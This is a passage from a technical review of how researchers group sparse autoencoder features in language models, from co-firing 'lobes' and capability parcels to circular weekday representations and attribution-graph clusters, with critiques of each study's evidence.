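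The groupings produced by different similarity measures have little in common. Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues compared them with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance agreement. The index was 0.002 between token graphs and decoder cosine, and 0.208 between token graphs and token counts. Two measures can therefore produce groups of almost the same purity while putting almost entirely different features together.

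Winnicki and colleagues built several views of one set of features. They started with SAEs on layers 20 and 21 of a Gemma model and kept only features that were specific to the biology textbook, using textbooks on history and geology for contrast. The first view is the Jaccard graph described above. The second is a tree that groups features whose written descriptions have similar meanings. The third uses a transcoder between the two layers to link features in layer 20 to features in layer 21.

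The strength of a link in the transcoder view is the product of five factors: whether the earlier feature is active, how well its direction matches what a transcoder feature reads, how strongly that transcoder feature fires, how well its output matches the later feature, and whether the later feature is active. Negative matches are set to zero, so the graph shows where one feature supports another but not where one suppresses another. The links are not claimed to be the model's unique causal structure, and links based on attribution are left to future work.

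These links also differ in kind from similarities. A strong link from a feature for lungs to one for oxygen would suggest that the first supports the second, not that they have the same role. Two features for lungs might have the same role without any link between them. To group features by role, a researcher would have to compare their patterns of incoming and outgoing links, as attribution similarity does.

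The textbook's chapters provide a partial outside check on the Jaccard graph. Winnicki and colleagues didn't use chapter labels to draw the graph, but their filter favoured features concentrated in particular chapters, so some of the match between graph and chapters was likely from the start. The effect of block length is harder to attribute to the filter, because the features were the same at every length.

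In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues also grouped one dictionary in more than one way. Besides the 814 clusters, they used k-means to group features active on the same prompts and, separately, features that change in the same way between a rejected response and a preferred one. They then used the groups to predict how training on the preferences would change the model. The predictions explained about 90% of the variation in the observed changes with the 814 clusters and 58% with the k-means groups. However, the k-means version also tried to predict changes on particular kinds of prompt, many of them rare, so the difference doesn't show that mutual information is the better measure.

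### When measures disagree

Disagreement between measures is informative only if each measure gives stable groups. If the features have no real boundaries, as in the ring of six, the cuts are arbitrary, and groups based on two measures could easily agree no better than chance. Arbitrary cuts might partly explain the index of 0.002. Repeating the clustering from ten starting points changed purity very little, but purity can stay the same while the groups change completely.

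If the groups are stable, it helps to look for a mundane explanation of the mismatch. When simple matching puts two features together and Jaccard doesn't, the likely reason is that both features rarely fire. If the clusters survive shuffling which blocks each feature fires in, with its frequency kept the same, they didn't depend on the features firing together.

Labels can also cause a mismatch. Winnicki and colleagues describe a feature labelled "yellow" that is linked by co-occurrence to one for national parks. Most of the sentences where both features fire are about Yellowstone. The link looks like a mistake if the features are compared by description, since "yellow" would be grouped with other colours. Here the description was misleading and the co-occurrence reflected a real pattern, though it came from a place name rather than a connection between colours and parks.

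In other cases both groupings may be right. For example, a model might have four features, for past-tense verbs in recipes, past-tense verbs in court reports, ingredients and legal terms. Decoder cosine might group the two verb features because both make similar verb endings more likely. Co-occurrence would pair one verb feature with ingredients and the other with legal terms. Neither grouping is an artefact if each predicts something its measure didn't use. Ablating either verb feature should have similar effects on verb endings, and the two cooking features should still fire together in cookbooks the researcher hasn't used. The verb group is the better candidate for a computational unit, since the cooking group might exist only because recipes mention ingredients.

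## Are large groups of co-firing features functional regions or topics?

The doubt about the cooking group also applies to much larger groups, including some that contain about half of a dictionary. Li and colleagues (preprint 2024, journal version 2025) call such groups lobes, after the lobes of the brain, though they describe the analogy as playful and not meant to be precise. A lobe of features might have a particular job, as Broca's area, a brain region involved in producing speech, does, or it might just be the set of features that a certain kind of text activates.

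### Two or three lobes

The study used an SAE with about 16,000 features on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b. On average, 41 features are active on each token. Li and colleagues ran the model on 50,000 documents from the Pile, a text collection that includes code, scientific papers, chat logs and parliamentary proceedings. They took up to 1,024 tokens from each document and split them into blocks of 256, for a total of at most 200,000 blocks. They then counted how often each pair of features fired in the same block, converted the counts into similarities, and ran spectral clustering with various numbers of clusters.

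With two clusters and phi as the similarity measure, one lobe was active mainly on code and mathematics and the other on English text. With three clusters, the English lobe split into a lobe for short messages and dialogue and another for long scientific papers. The code and mathematics lobe appeared with all five co-occurrence formulas, so it doesn't depend on the choice of phi.

Standard spectral clustering software normalises the Laplacian, which favours groups of similar size, so the roughly equal sizes of the two lobes don't show that half of the model's features are for code and mathematics.

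To find out what each lobe responds to, the researchers ran another 10,000 documents through the model. For each block, they recorded which lobe had the largest share of its features firing, then tallied the results by document type. The lobes matched kinds of text, even though the researchers hadn't used document types to form them. However, a grouping by topic would match document types just as well as a grouping by function.

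### Do the lobes match the decoder directions?

Li and colleagues identified the lobes using only data on when features fire, so they ran two tests of whether features in the same lobe also have similar decoder directions. The null hypothesis was that co-firing features are spread uniformly through the activation space.

One was to cluster the features again, this time by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions, and compare the two groupings using adjusted mutual information. This measures how well a feature's cluster in one grouping predicts its cluster in the other. It is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance agreement. For a baseline, they shuffled the labels of the cosine clusters.

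The other was to train a logistic regression, a simple classifier, to predict a feature's lobe from its decoder direction. They trained it on 80% of the features, tested it on the remaining 20%, and averaged the accuracy over the lobes so that always guessing the largest lobe would not help. For this baseline, they replaced the decoder directions with random ones of length 1.

Phi gave the best match in both tests, at 954 standard deviations above the baseline for mutual information and 74 for the classifier. The researchers conclude that the lobes are "real and not a statistical fluke".

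These figures rule out chance, but they don't measure how closely the two groupings match. With so many features, shuffled labels rarely match well, so even a weak relationship lies many standard deviations from the baseline. Suppose each method had divided 16,384 features into two equal groups. By a rough calculation, the shuffled scores would have a standard deviation of about 0.00006, and an adjusted mutual information of only 0.06 would be 954 standard deviations above chance. Two groupings that agree on about 64% of features would get that score, compared with 50% agreement by chance. With ten equal groups, a score of about 0.16 would be that far above chance.

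The tests show that features that fire in the same documents tend to have similar directions. This also holds for pairs of features, without any clustering. Phi was higher between a feature and its nearest neighbours by cosine than between that feature and random ones. The effect was weaker in layer 0 than in layer 12.

But the tests can't show that the lobes have sharp boundaries. Both baselines remove every connection between firing and direction, so any connection is enough to beat them. Even if the features formed a continuous scale from literary prose to source code, with nearby features firing together and having similar directions, we could cut the scale in the middle and a classifier could predict almost perfectly which half a feature is in. The two groupings would also agree well if both cut the scale in about the same place.

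Li and colleagues have some separate evidence that the decoder directions are unevenly spread. They estimated the entropy of the whole set, which measures how spread out it is, and compared it with the entropy of a Gaussian distribution of the same overall shape. They report strong clustering, particularly in the middle layers. But a set of directions can differ from a Gaussian without forming separate groups, and Li and colleagues leave open whether the lobes account for the difference.

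The tests also don't show that the model uses a lobe as a part. The study reports no ablation of a lobe, so it doesn't show how removing one would affect the model's output. Co-firing isn't evidence that these features interact, because they all describe the same layer and a transformer passes information only from earlier layers to later ones. While the model processes a fixed text, no feature in this dictionary can cause another to fire. Two features fire together because something in the text or in earlier layers activates both. A lobe could still be a computational unit if later layers used its features in a common way, but testing this would require intervening on the features.

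### How topics alone could produce lobes

Features can form clean groups because they share a topic, even if they are otherwise unrelated. Suppose half of all blocks are code and half are prose, and two code features each fire in 40% of code blocks and never in prose. Within code they fire independently, so whether one fires doesn't change the probability that the other does.

In 1,000 blocks, each feature fires in 200. Both fire in 0.4 × 0.4 × 500 = 80 blocks. If they were independent over the whole corpus, we would expect only 0.2 × 0.2 × 1,000 = 40. Phi is therefore

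(0.08 − 0.04)/(0.2 × 0.8) = 0.25

Now take a prose feature that fires in 40% of prose blocks and never in code. It never fires together with a code feature, so phi for such a pair is

(0 − 0.04)/(0.2 × 0.8) = −0.25

If the dictionary has 100 features of each kind, every pair within a kind scores 0.25 and every pair across kinds scores −0.25. Setting the negative scores to zero splits the graph into two disconnected pieces, so the normalised Laplacian has two eigenvalues of 0, and all the others are about 1.01. The eigengap rule gives two clusters, and spectral clustering finds them without error, but they come entirely from the mixture of texts.

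The match with decoder directions could arise in a similar way. Suppose the model's activation on every code token contains a general "code" vector plus a vector for the specific token, with equal lengths and at right angles. An SAE with a separate feature for the "code" vector would need two active features on each code token. It would need only one if it included the "code" vector in the decoder direction of every token-specific code feature. Any two of these features would then have a cosine of 0.5. If prose features were built the same way around an unrelated "prose" vector, their cosine with code features would be 0. Both tests against decoder directions would succeed, even if no later layer treated the code features as a group.

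Statisticians have long used topic models to describe text. In a basic topic model, hidden topics explain why certain words appear in the same documents, and the words are independent once the topics are known. *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models* (2025) applies this idea to SAEs.

The obvious check is to measure similarity within a single kind of text. In the example, phi falls to 0 if we count only code blocks. Real corpora are harder because topics contain smaller topics. Suppose half of the code blocks are Python, and our two code features fire independently in 80% of Python blocks and in no others. Each still fires in 40% of code blocks, but their phi within code is now 0.67. Someone who controlled for code but not for programming language would find a strong correlation and might mistake it for interaction between the features.

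The mixture of texts also affects which lobes appear. Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues report a family of code-like features in GPT-2 Small, along with families for punctuation and for languages and scripts. We would expect these families because their synthetic corpus contained Python code and passages in several languages. In a corpus of novels and newspapers, the most prominent division among the same features would probably be different.

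### The case for topic-level groups

The lobes may still reflect real structure in the model. Information about the kind of text helps a language model make predictions, because the same opening bracket should lead to different predictions in a program and in a novel. If the model's activations contain a general "code" vector, then organisation by topic is a property of its representations and not only of the corpus.

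The comparison between layers offers some support for this. Li and colleagues note that many features in early layers correspond to a single token. By layer 12, the model has been able to combine information from the surrounding text, and the link between co-firing and direction is stronger there. If the link came only from which tokens tend to appear in the same documents, we would expect it to be about as strong in layer 0. The comparison covers just two layers, each with a different SAE, so it is suggestive at best.

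Topic-level groups may also be useful for coarse work. A researcher looking for features related to programming errors could halve the search by starting with the code lobe. Li and colleagues point out that neuroscientists can study single neurons, groups of neurons, or groups of groups, and that nobody knows in advance which scale will be the most fruitful. They suggest that the same may be true of SAE features.

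However, a lobe is too large for ablation to be very informative. Each half of this dictionary has around 8,000 features, and the code lobe probably includes most of the features that are specific to code. Silencing them all would surely make the model worse at code, whether or not they work together.

### A map with 270 parcels

In *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) make a stronger claim, that their groups of features are functional units rather than arbitrary clusters, and support it with interventions. They divide the SAE features of Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B-IT and Llama-3.1-8B into a few hundred groups, which they call parcels after the divisions in maps of the brain. They also group features by when they fire, though not with spectral clustering, so the parcels could still be topics rather than functional regions.

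The researchers used 5,683 papers about language models to list 45 capabilities, such as causal reasoning and verification, and the benchmark datasets that test them. They ran the models on questions and answers from these datasets and averaged each feature's activation over each sentence of the answer. A feature's profile is the list of these averages for all the sentences. Gemma-2-2B has 26 layers with 16,384 features each, or about 426,000 features. The researchers dropped features that were active in 3% of sentences or fewer, and then the less selective half of the rest. The atlas therefore leaves out rare features, which can be among the most specific in a dictionary.

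They then compressed the profiles and assigned each feature to the parcel with the lowest cost:

cost = 1 − cosine(feature's profile, parcel's average profile) + 0.01 × average distance in layers

The last term penalises assigning a feature to a parcel whose features are mostly in distant layers. For a feature in layer 5 and a parcel entirely in layer 15, the penalty is 0.01 × 10 = 0.1, so the feature would join that parcel over one in its own layer only if the cosine were more than 0.1 higher. If parcels are concentrated in neighbouring layers, the penalty is part of the reason, so the concentration is only weak evidence that the model performs each function at a particular depth.

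To choose the number of parcels, Sun and colleagues scored every multiple of 10 up to 300. The gap statistic, which compares how tight the clusters are with how tight they would be in structureless data, made up 40% of the score. The quality of the parcels' written descriptions, as rated by a language model, made up 30%, and the lack of overlap between the descriptions made up the other 30%. The highest-scoring number was 270 for both Gemma models and 240 for Llama.

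60% of the score depends on descriptions that a language model both wrote and judged. Sun and colleagues acknowledge this and say they used the ratings only to choose a level of detail, not to validate the atlas. That is a sensible way to make a readable map, but it means 270 is not an estimate of how many parts the model has. They also rescaled each component of the score to run from 0 to 1 over the numbers they tried, so trying a different range could change which number scores highest.

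The parcels have names like "Country Identification", "Medical Disease Knowledge" and "Contradiction Analysis". The first two could easily be topics. The third sounds like an operation, and its description refers to whether a premise refutes a hypothesis. But premise-hypothesis pairs are also the standard format of natural language inference benchmarks. A group of features that responds to this format, or to the words such answers contain, would have much the same profile as a group that detects contradictions. The language model that wrote the descriptions was also given information about which datasets activated each parcel, so it may have named parcels after the tasks.

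#### Do the descriptions predict anything?

Some of the evidence for the parcels would be the same if they were topics. The texts that most strongly activate a parcel are more similar to one another (0.638 on average) than to the top texts of other parcels (0.433). Human annotators rated 56 of 60 sampled descriptions as fully or partly adequate. Repeating the clustering with 16 combinations of settings gave parcels with an average overlap of 0.786, well above chance, but every run used the same features and texts.

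In a harder test on 40 held-out datasets, a language model read the parcel descriptions and predicted which parcels each example would activate. Its predictions were better than those based on random clusters, neurons or keywords. Their correlation with actual activations was 0.210 for Gemma-2-9B-IT, against 0.150 for the best alternative, and 0.270 for Llama, against 0.170. The descriptions therefore help predict activations on new data, but only modestly. However, accurate topic labels would also pass this test, because a "medical" parcel should fire on new medical questions.

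Parcel activity in Gemma-2-2B also predicted the brain activity of people listening to stories slightly better than the model's ordinary activations did, with a correlation of 0.407 against 0.367. This doesn't show that the model computes with parcels, because a story's content affects both the listener's brain and the model's features.

#### What happened when the researchers intervened?

Sun and colleagues steered Gemma-2-2B by adding the decoder directions of all the features in a parcel at once. They measured how similar the model's answers were in meaning to the parcel's description, and report that the similarity increased after steering.

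The scoring makes success more likely because it keeps the highest score over several steering strengths and excludes examples in which the answer didn't change. If steering changed the similarity only at random, the best of four independent attempts would beat the original answer in 15 cases out of 16. Attempts at different strengths are not independent, so the bias is probably smaller. Steering randomly chosen groups under the same rules would have shown how large it is, but the methods describe no such comparison for this test. Even that comparison would not show whether the parcel is a topic or a functional unit, because pushing the model towards medical vocabulary would make its answers more medical in either case.

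In another experiment, the researchers suppressed either the parcels most strongly linked to a capability or unrelated parcels, and measured the drop in the log probability of correct answers on datasets for that capability. In Llama, the drop was 1.082 for the linked parcels and 0.172 for the unrelated ones. In Gemma-2-9B-IT, the drops were 0.110 and 0.034. This is better evidence than a change in output alone, because suppressing the linked parcels had a larger effect in both models.

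However, parcels were linked to capabilities partly by how much steering or suppressing them changed the answers, so we would expect the linked parcels to have larger effects. The other criteria were how active a parcel was on the relevant datasets and how similar its description was to the capability's. Suppression here also doesn't set features to zero. It subtracts each feature's decoder direction multiplied by the feature's maximum activation, even if the feature is inactive, so it can push the model into states that it would never reach by itself.

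Sun and colleagues compared responses in which Gemma-2-2B refused a harmful request with responses in which it complied. They then strengthened up to three parcels that were more active in the refusals and weakened up to three that were more active in the compliant responses. This raised the model's refusal rate on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, from 38.3% to 98.6%. They had chosen the steering strength using examples separate from the test data.

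The same method had much smaller effects elsewhere. In Llama, refusals on AdvBench rose from 72.4% to 79.8%. Sycophantic answers, in which the model gives in to a user's wrong suggestion, fell from 28.4% to 26.4% in Gemma-2-2B. On questions that test for bias about disability, Gemma-2-9B-IT's share of fair answers fell from 88.4% to 84.8% after steering.

The large effect on AdvBench shows that these parcels contain directions that strongly affect refusal. It doesn't show that the model uses the parcels to recognise harm, because every request in AdvBench is harmful and a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. If the parcels are units for judging harm, strengthening them should leave answers to harmless questions about chemistry or medicine mostly unchanged.

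## Do clusters of similar feature directions reveal multi-dimensional concepts?

A lobe has thousands of features, so it is hard to see what they could all do together. A small cluster might be a better candidate for a computational unit, particularly if the model uses more than one direction to store some concepts. A single direction works well for something that comes in degrees, but the days of the week form a cycle, which fits on a circle and therefore needs two directions.

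*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud et al., 2024) used clusters of SAE features to search for multi-dimensional concepts. The paper calls them "irreducible multi-dimensional features", but "concept" is clearer because an SAE feature always has a single direction.

### Why the features should point in similar directions

Suppose the model's activations for weekdays lie on a circle. An SAE could reconstruct them with two features whose directions span the plane, but both would be active on almost every weekday token. Training penalises active features, so it favours many features that point to different parts of the circle, with only a few active at a time. Neighbouring features then have similar decoder directions, and clustering by cosine similarity should group them.

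If n features are evenly spaced around the circle, neighbours have a cosine of cos(360°/n), which is 0.97 for 24 features, 0.71 for 8 and 0 for 4. Features on opposite sides have a cosine of −1 however many there are. The cluster therefore depends on a chain of similar neighbours, and an algorithm set to find too many clusters could cut the chain anywhere, as with the ring of six.

Engels and colleagues tested the idea on synthetic data with two circles in separate planes. They trained an SAE with 64 features and used spectral clustering to divide them into two clusters, which matched the two planes exactly. The test shows that the method can work when the number of clusters is known, but in a real model that number is unknown.

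It is also uncertain how often real SAEs cover a curve with many features. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, found that SAEs trained on points on a circle kept improving slightly as they used dozens of features. When the points also varied in their distance from the centre, the improvement stopped early. The second case may be closer to real activations, since weekday activations in GPT-2 vary in strength and look more like a cone than a circle. If real SAEs do use many features per curve, common concepts could take up features that would otherwise represent rare ones. In a simulation where extra features for one common concept kept reducing the loss, an SAE with 100 million features learned only 3 million distinct concepts.

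### From a cluster to a circle

A cluster is only a list of features, which doesn't show the cluster's shape. To see it, Engels and colleagues ran the SAE on many activations, kept those on which at least one feature in the cluster was active, and rebuilt each one using only the cluster's features. They then used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the directions along which the rebuilt activations vary most, and plotted the activations along two of these directions at a time.

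A two-dimensional plot doesn't guarantee a two-dimensional concept, because two unrelated features also span a plane. Engels and colleagues call a concept reducible if some rotation and shift of the axes splits it into parts a and b that meet either of two conditions:

- The parts are independent, so p(a, b) = p(a)p(b). Latitude and longitude might be like this.
- The concept is a mixture of cases that never occur together, at least one of which needs fewer dimensions. Breeds of dog might be like this, with a separate direction for each breed.

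Real data rarely meet these conditions exactly, so the researchers measure how close a concept comes to each. The separability index is

S = min I(a; b)

where I is mutual information and the minimum is over rotations of the plane. A value near 0 means that some pair of axes makes the parts independent. The mixture index is

M = max P( |v·f + c| < ε √E[(v·f + c)²] )

Here f is a point in the plane, the maximum is over all directions v and offsets c, and ε is 0.1. In effect, M is the share of points inside a narrow band laid across the plane at the angle and position that capture the most points. Two equally common features that are never active together put half the points on each of two lines, so M is at least 0.5. For an evenly filled circle, M is about 0.22. Seven equally common points around a circle give 2/7, or about 0.29, because one band can cover two of them.

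An irreducible concept should have a high S and a low M. But both indices describe only how the activations are distributed, so a concept could pass both tests even if the model never used it. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that their definitions don't involve interventions.

### How many clusters looked like this?

Engels and colleagues ran spectral clustering on about 25,000 features from layer 7 of GPT-2 Small, dividing them into 1,000 clusters. They looked at plots of roughly 500 clusters and found three striking circles, which showed the days of the week, months of the year and years of the 20th century in calendar order.

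The indices also ranked these clusters highly. By S × (1 − M), the weekday cluster came 9th of 1,000, the year cluster 15th and the month cluster 28th. When the researchers combined the two indices differently, weekdays and years moved up slightly, but months fell to 105th. Clusters for the word "such" and for "B" were also near the top of the first ranking. The indices therefore seem useful for shortlisting clusters, but a high rank is weak evidence that a cluster represents a concept with a structure like that of weekdays or months.

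Mistral 7B's dictionary had 65,536 features, too many for the researchers to run spectral clustering easily. Instead, they linked each feature to its two nearest neighbours by cosine similarity, dropped links below 0.5, and used the connected components as clusters. This gave about 2,700 clusters, of which they inspected roughly 2,000. They again found circles for weekdays and months, but no other obviously interesting and irreducible concepts. The weekday cluster appeared across a fairly wide range of thresholds, but a very low threshold merged all the features and a very high one separated them.

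The yield was therefore about 3 in 500 for GPT-2 and 2 in 2,000 for Mistral. These rates may understate how common such concepts are, because people looked for recognisable shapes in two-dimensional plots. Circles were already familiar from earlier research on modular addition, while a shape that needs five dimensions might look like noise in every plot. Even so, the search gives no reason to think a typical cluster of similar directions is a multi-dimensional concept.

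HDBSCAN gives similarly mixed results on decoder directions. In GPT-2 Small, it has grouped weekday features with one for "yesterday" and found clusters for compass directions and for different uses of the word "side". But it labels more than 90% of features in every layer of Gemma-2-2B as noise, and even in the best layer of GPT-2 Small it clusters only about 35% of features. The example clusters are hand-picked and lack causal tests, so they are only qualitative evidence that similar directions can have related meanings.

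### What did the interventions test?

Engels and colleagues also report that models use circular representations to calculate with weekdays and months. They gave three models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", with 49 combinations for weekdays and 144 for months. The models whose features they clustered were not the same as the models they intervened on.

| Model | Clustering of SAE features | Correct on weekdays | Correct on months | Intervention |
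|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | spectral | 8 of 49 | 10 of 144 | none |
| Mistral 7B | connected components | 31 of 49 | 125 of 144 | circles found with probes; plane of the weekday cluster |
| Llama 3 8B | none | 29 of 49 | 143 of 144 | circles found with probes |

GPT-2 has the circles but can't do the tasks, so there was no calculation to intervene on. There is therefore no causal evidence that the model uses the clusters found by spectral clustering.

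The main experiments used circles that the researchers found without an SAE. They took the model's activations on the day or month in the task prompts, reduced them to five dimensions with PCA, and trained a probe, a simple linear map, to place each day or month at its position on a circle. To change Monday to Thursday, for example, they moved the activation to Thursday's position in the plane and set everything outside the plane to its average over all prompts. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a Thursday prompt. These results are good evidence that the planes encode the day or month, but they aren't evidence about clustering, because the probe was trained on the correct labels.

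Engels and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment that did use a cluster. They fitted a circle in the plane they had found from Mistral's layer 8 weekday cluster, then repeated the intervention. They measured the original answer's score minus the new answer's score, so a more negative number means a stronger effect. The cluster's plane gave −2.01, compared with −2.58 for a probe trained directly on the layer's activations. When they applied both to layer 6 without retraining, the cluster's plane gave −2.32 and the probe gave 0.029.

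This is the best causal evidence that a cluster of similar directions can help find something the model uses. The SAE was trained on general text, and the cluster came from its decoder directions alone, so the plane wasn't chosen to fit the arithmetic prompts. But this is one cluster in one model, and the researchers still used day labels to fit the circle. They also moved the activation within the plane rather than changing the cluster's features. Because they averaged out everything else, the result shows that the plane alone can provide the information about the day needed for the answer, but the model may normally use other information as well. Repeating the procedure with planes from other clusters would show how much the result depends on using this particular plane.

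### Spanning a curve or covering it in patches

Bhalla and colleagues argue that the features for one concept often don't have similar directions, contrary to what Engels and colleagues expected. They study concept manifolds, which are smooth, curved sets of activations, such as a circle for weekdays or a curve for temperatures. An SAE can represent a manifold in several ways.

One way is compact capture, in which a small, fixed group of features rebuilds every point. If S is the group and k is the number of dimensions of the flat space containing the curve, the group captures the curve when |S| ≤ k and

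‖x − Σᵢ zᵢ(x)dᵢ‖ ≤ t

for every point x on the curve. The sum is over the features in S, zᵢ is feature i's activation, dᵢ is its decoder direction and t is a small tolerance. A circle has k = 2, even though a single angle is enough to locate a point on it.

The alternative is tiling, in which many features each cover a patch of the curve. If the patches barely overlap, the curve is "shattered", and the active feature changes as we move along it. If several redundant features cover each patch, the representation is "diluted".

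| | Size of group | Which features fire together | Pairwise links between features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compact capture | about k | all of them | mostly positive |
| Shattering | much larger than k | few or none | mostly negative |
| Dilution | much larger than k | those covering the same patch | mixed |

Clustering by co-occurrence on the same token should easily recover a captured curve, because its features all fire together, but it may split a tiled one. Under shattering, for example, features for Monday and Thursday would have no direct link. In a diluted representation, nearby features do fire together, but clustering could still divide the circle into arcs and return each as a separate group.

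Cosine similarity can fail in either case. The features that capture a curve may be nearly at right angles. Bhalla and colleagues' theorem about when capture succeeds requires that no two decoder directions have a cosine above 1/(2k − 1), which is 1/3 for a circle. The Mistral search dropped every link below 0.5, so it would have separated two such features unless other features connected them. Cosine similarity can also miss tiles, because features for neighbouring patches need not have similar directions, especially if there are few features or the curve bends through many dimensions.

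The physics model that Bhalla and colleagues use to find both kinds of group is the Ising model. Let sᵢ be +1 if feature i is active and −1 if it isn't. The model gives each pattern of activity a probability

p(s) ∝ exp( Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ )

where the first sum is over pairs of features. The term hᵢ accounts for how often feature i fires, and Jᵢⱼ measures the link between two features after accounting for all the others. The researchers group features by the absolute value of J. In theory, spectral clustering of these values should find clear groups under both capture and shattering but not under dilution, where the signs are mixed.

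### Does the theory fit real dictionaries?

Bhalla and colleagues first tested the theory on 48 synthetic manifolds, including circles, spheres and helices, in a 128-dimensional space. Each sample combined four of them. The SAEs had 512 features and could use between 3 and 25 at a time. Compact capture was best at around four active features and worsened with fewer or many more. The Ising links matched the true manifolds most clearly at about 8 to 16 active features, so a dictionary's groups can be recovered even when capture isn't ideal.

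They then trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, with dictionaries of about 33,000 or 66,000 features, and analysed the SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variance. They used text about temperatures, colours, ages, days, years and other concepts whose values they knew. For each concept, they added features one at a time and measured how well the group reconstructed the activations. Reconstruction kept improving well beyond k features before levelling off, so these SAEs were mostly in the diluted regime, which is the hardest for clustering.

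Individual features covered parts of a concept, with no single obvious way to group them. Among the features for years, some were active in one part of the range, while others responded to the last digit and so were active for every tenth year. A feature for years ending in 7 belongs with the other year features, but it could also belong with features for the number 7.

Bhalla and colleagues compared five similarity measures on colours, days and temperature. Ising links and conditional co-activation (how often one feature fires when another does) separated the three concepts most clearly, while decoder cosine and activation correlation failed to separate them. In GPT-2 and Mistral, however, decoder cosine revealed the circles, and Jaccard similarity gave no comparably interesting clusters.

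The comparison was very small, with three features per concept, giving 9 pairs within concepts and 27 between them. The choice of features may also partly explain the low cosines within concepts. Elsewhere in the study, the researchers pick features one by one for how much each adds to those already chosen, which favours features with different directions, and they may have chosen these nine in the same way. The test shows that cosine can miss a concept, but it is too small to establish which measure works best across a dictionary.

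The Ising method also found separate groups for temperature, colours and political bias without using labels, along with an unexpected group for uncertainty in scientific measurements. Bhalla and colleagues still describe grouping features after training as unreliable and as a workaround. In their causal test, they moved activations between the average positions of known values, such as Wednesday and Thursday, and the model's output changed smoothly. However, they got these positions from labelled text, not from the feature groups. Most of the evidence from Engels and colleagues has the same gap.

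### Does the arrangement matter?

Superposition alone doesn't explain why the feature directions for the days of the week are arranged in order. In the simplest version of the theory, any overlap between directions is interference, so it shouldn't matter much which features overlap. But if Monday's direction is closer to Tuesday's than to Thursday's, and the same pattern holds around the whole week, the directions' positions carry information that a list of labeled features leaves out.

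A feature cluster also leaves out the order of the seven days. The circle appears only when someone reconstructs the activations and plots them. If the model calculates with positions on the circle, the computational unit is the plane and the arrangement of the days in it, and the cluster is a way to find that unit. Engels and colleagues have some evidence for this from one of the circles they found with a probe. When they moved the activation in layer 5 of Mistral to many points inside and outside the circle, the model's answer depended mainly on the angle.

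It is less clear whether the positions between the days mean anything. In layer 30 of Mistral, phrases like "very early on Tuesday" lie closer to Monday, and "very late on Tuesday" closer to Wednesday, as they would if the circle represented continuous time. But *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) reports that the model's sensitivity to movement around the circle follows a sevenfold pattern, consistent with seven separate states and nothing meaningful between them. Part of this pattern comes from the model's scores for the weekday words, which weakens the evidence for separate states inside the model. The smooth changes that Bhalla and colleagues observed are also inconclusive, since blending two separate states could also shift probability gradually from one day to the next.

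The circle could also come from correlations in the training text. *Spokes, not a Ring* cites work showing that such correlations can produce cyclical arrangements, though it doesn't dismiss the weekday circle as spurious. A model could still use an arrangement that began this way, as Mistral seems to. If the days are seven separate states, one feature per day loses little, and a cluster of those features is a fair description of the concept. Temperature would be harder, because dividing a continuous range into features, or those features into clusters, puts boundaries where the concept may have none.

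## Do clusters in attribution graphs match the steps of known circuits?

Attribution graphs make it easier to check whether a clustering method recovers the steps a model takes, because researchers have already worked out roughly what those steps are for a few prompts by hand. The usual test case is the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Models seem to answer it by recalling Texas and then its capital, with some direct paths from Dallas to Austin.

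### How people group the Dallas circuit

Birardi (2025), in *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, cites an estimate that an experienced researcher needs about two hours to interpret the attribution graph for one prompt. The researcher spends most of that time examining the texts on which each node fires most strongly and the output tokens it most directly promotes or suppresses. The researcher then merges nodes that seem to serve the same function on the prompt.

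This work grouped MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct into eight supernodes: Dallas, Texas, state, capital, location, "say Austin", "say a capital" and "say a location". The "say" groups promote an answer. A public hand-made version for transcoder features in Gemma-2-2B has only 22 features in five groups.

Both kinds of evidence are local, covering only the text around the token where a node fires and the node's immediate effect on the output. *ADAG* tested how much this leaves out, using 128 random neurons from each layer of Llama. The eight preceding tokens explained a neuron's activation well only in the first three layers. In the first layer, the neuron that contributed most to a prediction was on an earlier token more than half the time. Someone who relies only on local evidence could therefore misjudge what a node is for.

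### How ADAG compares two nodes

*ADAG*, from April 2026, describes each node by its causes and effects in the whole prompt. It uses gradients, which estimate how much one quantity changes when another changes slightly. The method first makes the model locally linear by freezing certain operations at the values they have on the prompt, then keeps the neurons that contribute enough to the five most likely next tokens. Each remaining neuron gets two lists of numbers:

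- Its input attribution has one entry per prompt token, equal to the token's embedding times the gradient of the neuron's activation with respect to that embedding.
- Its output contribution has one entry per candidate answer, equal to the neuron's activation times the gradient of the answer's score with respect to that activation.

For each prompt, the method calculates the cosine similarity a of two neurons' input attributions and the cosine similarity c of their output contributions. It sets negative values to zero and combines the two with a harmonic mean:

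similarity = 2ac/(a + c)

The harmonic mean is low unless both numbers are high. If a is 0.9 and c is 0.1, the ordinary average is 0.5 but the harmonic mean is 0.18. If c is −0.3 instead, the ordinary average is 0.3, while the harmonic mean is 0 because negative values are clamped to 0. This separates neurons that respond to the same words but push the answer in opposite directions.

The final similarity between two neurons is their average similarity over the prompts on which both survived pruning, or 0 if there are none. Prompts on which only one survived don't lower the score. A pair that appears together once with a similarity of 0.8 therefore scores higher than a pair that appears together forty times with an average of 0.7, although the second score is much better supported.

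Spectral clustering with the normalised Laplacian then divides the neurons into k groups. The researchers set k by hand to 64 for the state capitals, 20 for a set of medical prompts and 256 for two-digit addition.

These experiments all cluster MLP neurons, not transcoder features, so they are only indirect evidence about feature clusters. The method can be applied to any attribution graph, but features are meant to be more specific than neurons, so feature clusters could be better or worse than neuron clusters.

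### Could it merge two steps into one?

The profiles don't show which node comes first, because input attributions go all the way back to the prompt tokens and output contributions go all the way forward to the answers. For example, if the Dallas neurons activate the Texas neurons, and those promote "Austin", both sets depend on the word "Dallas" and promote "Austin".

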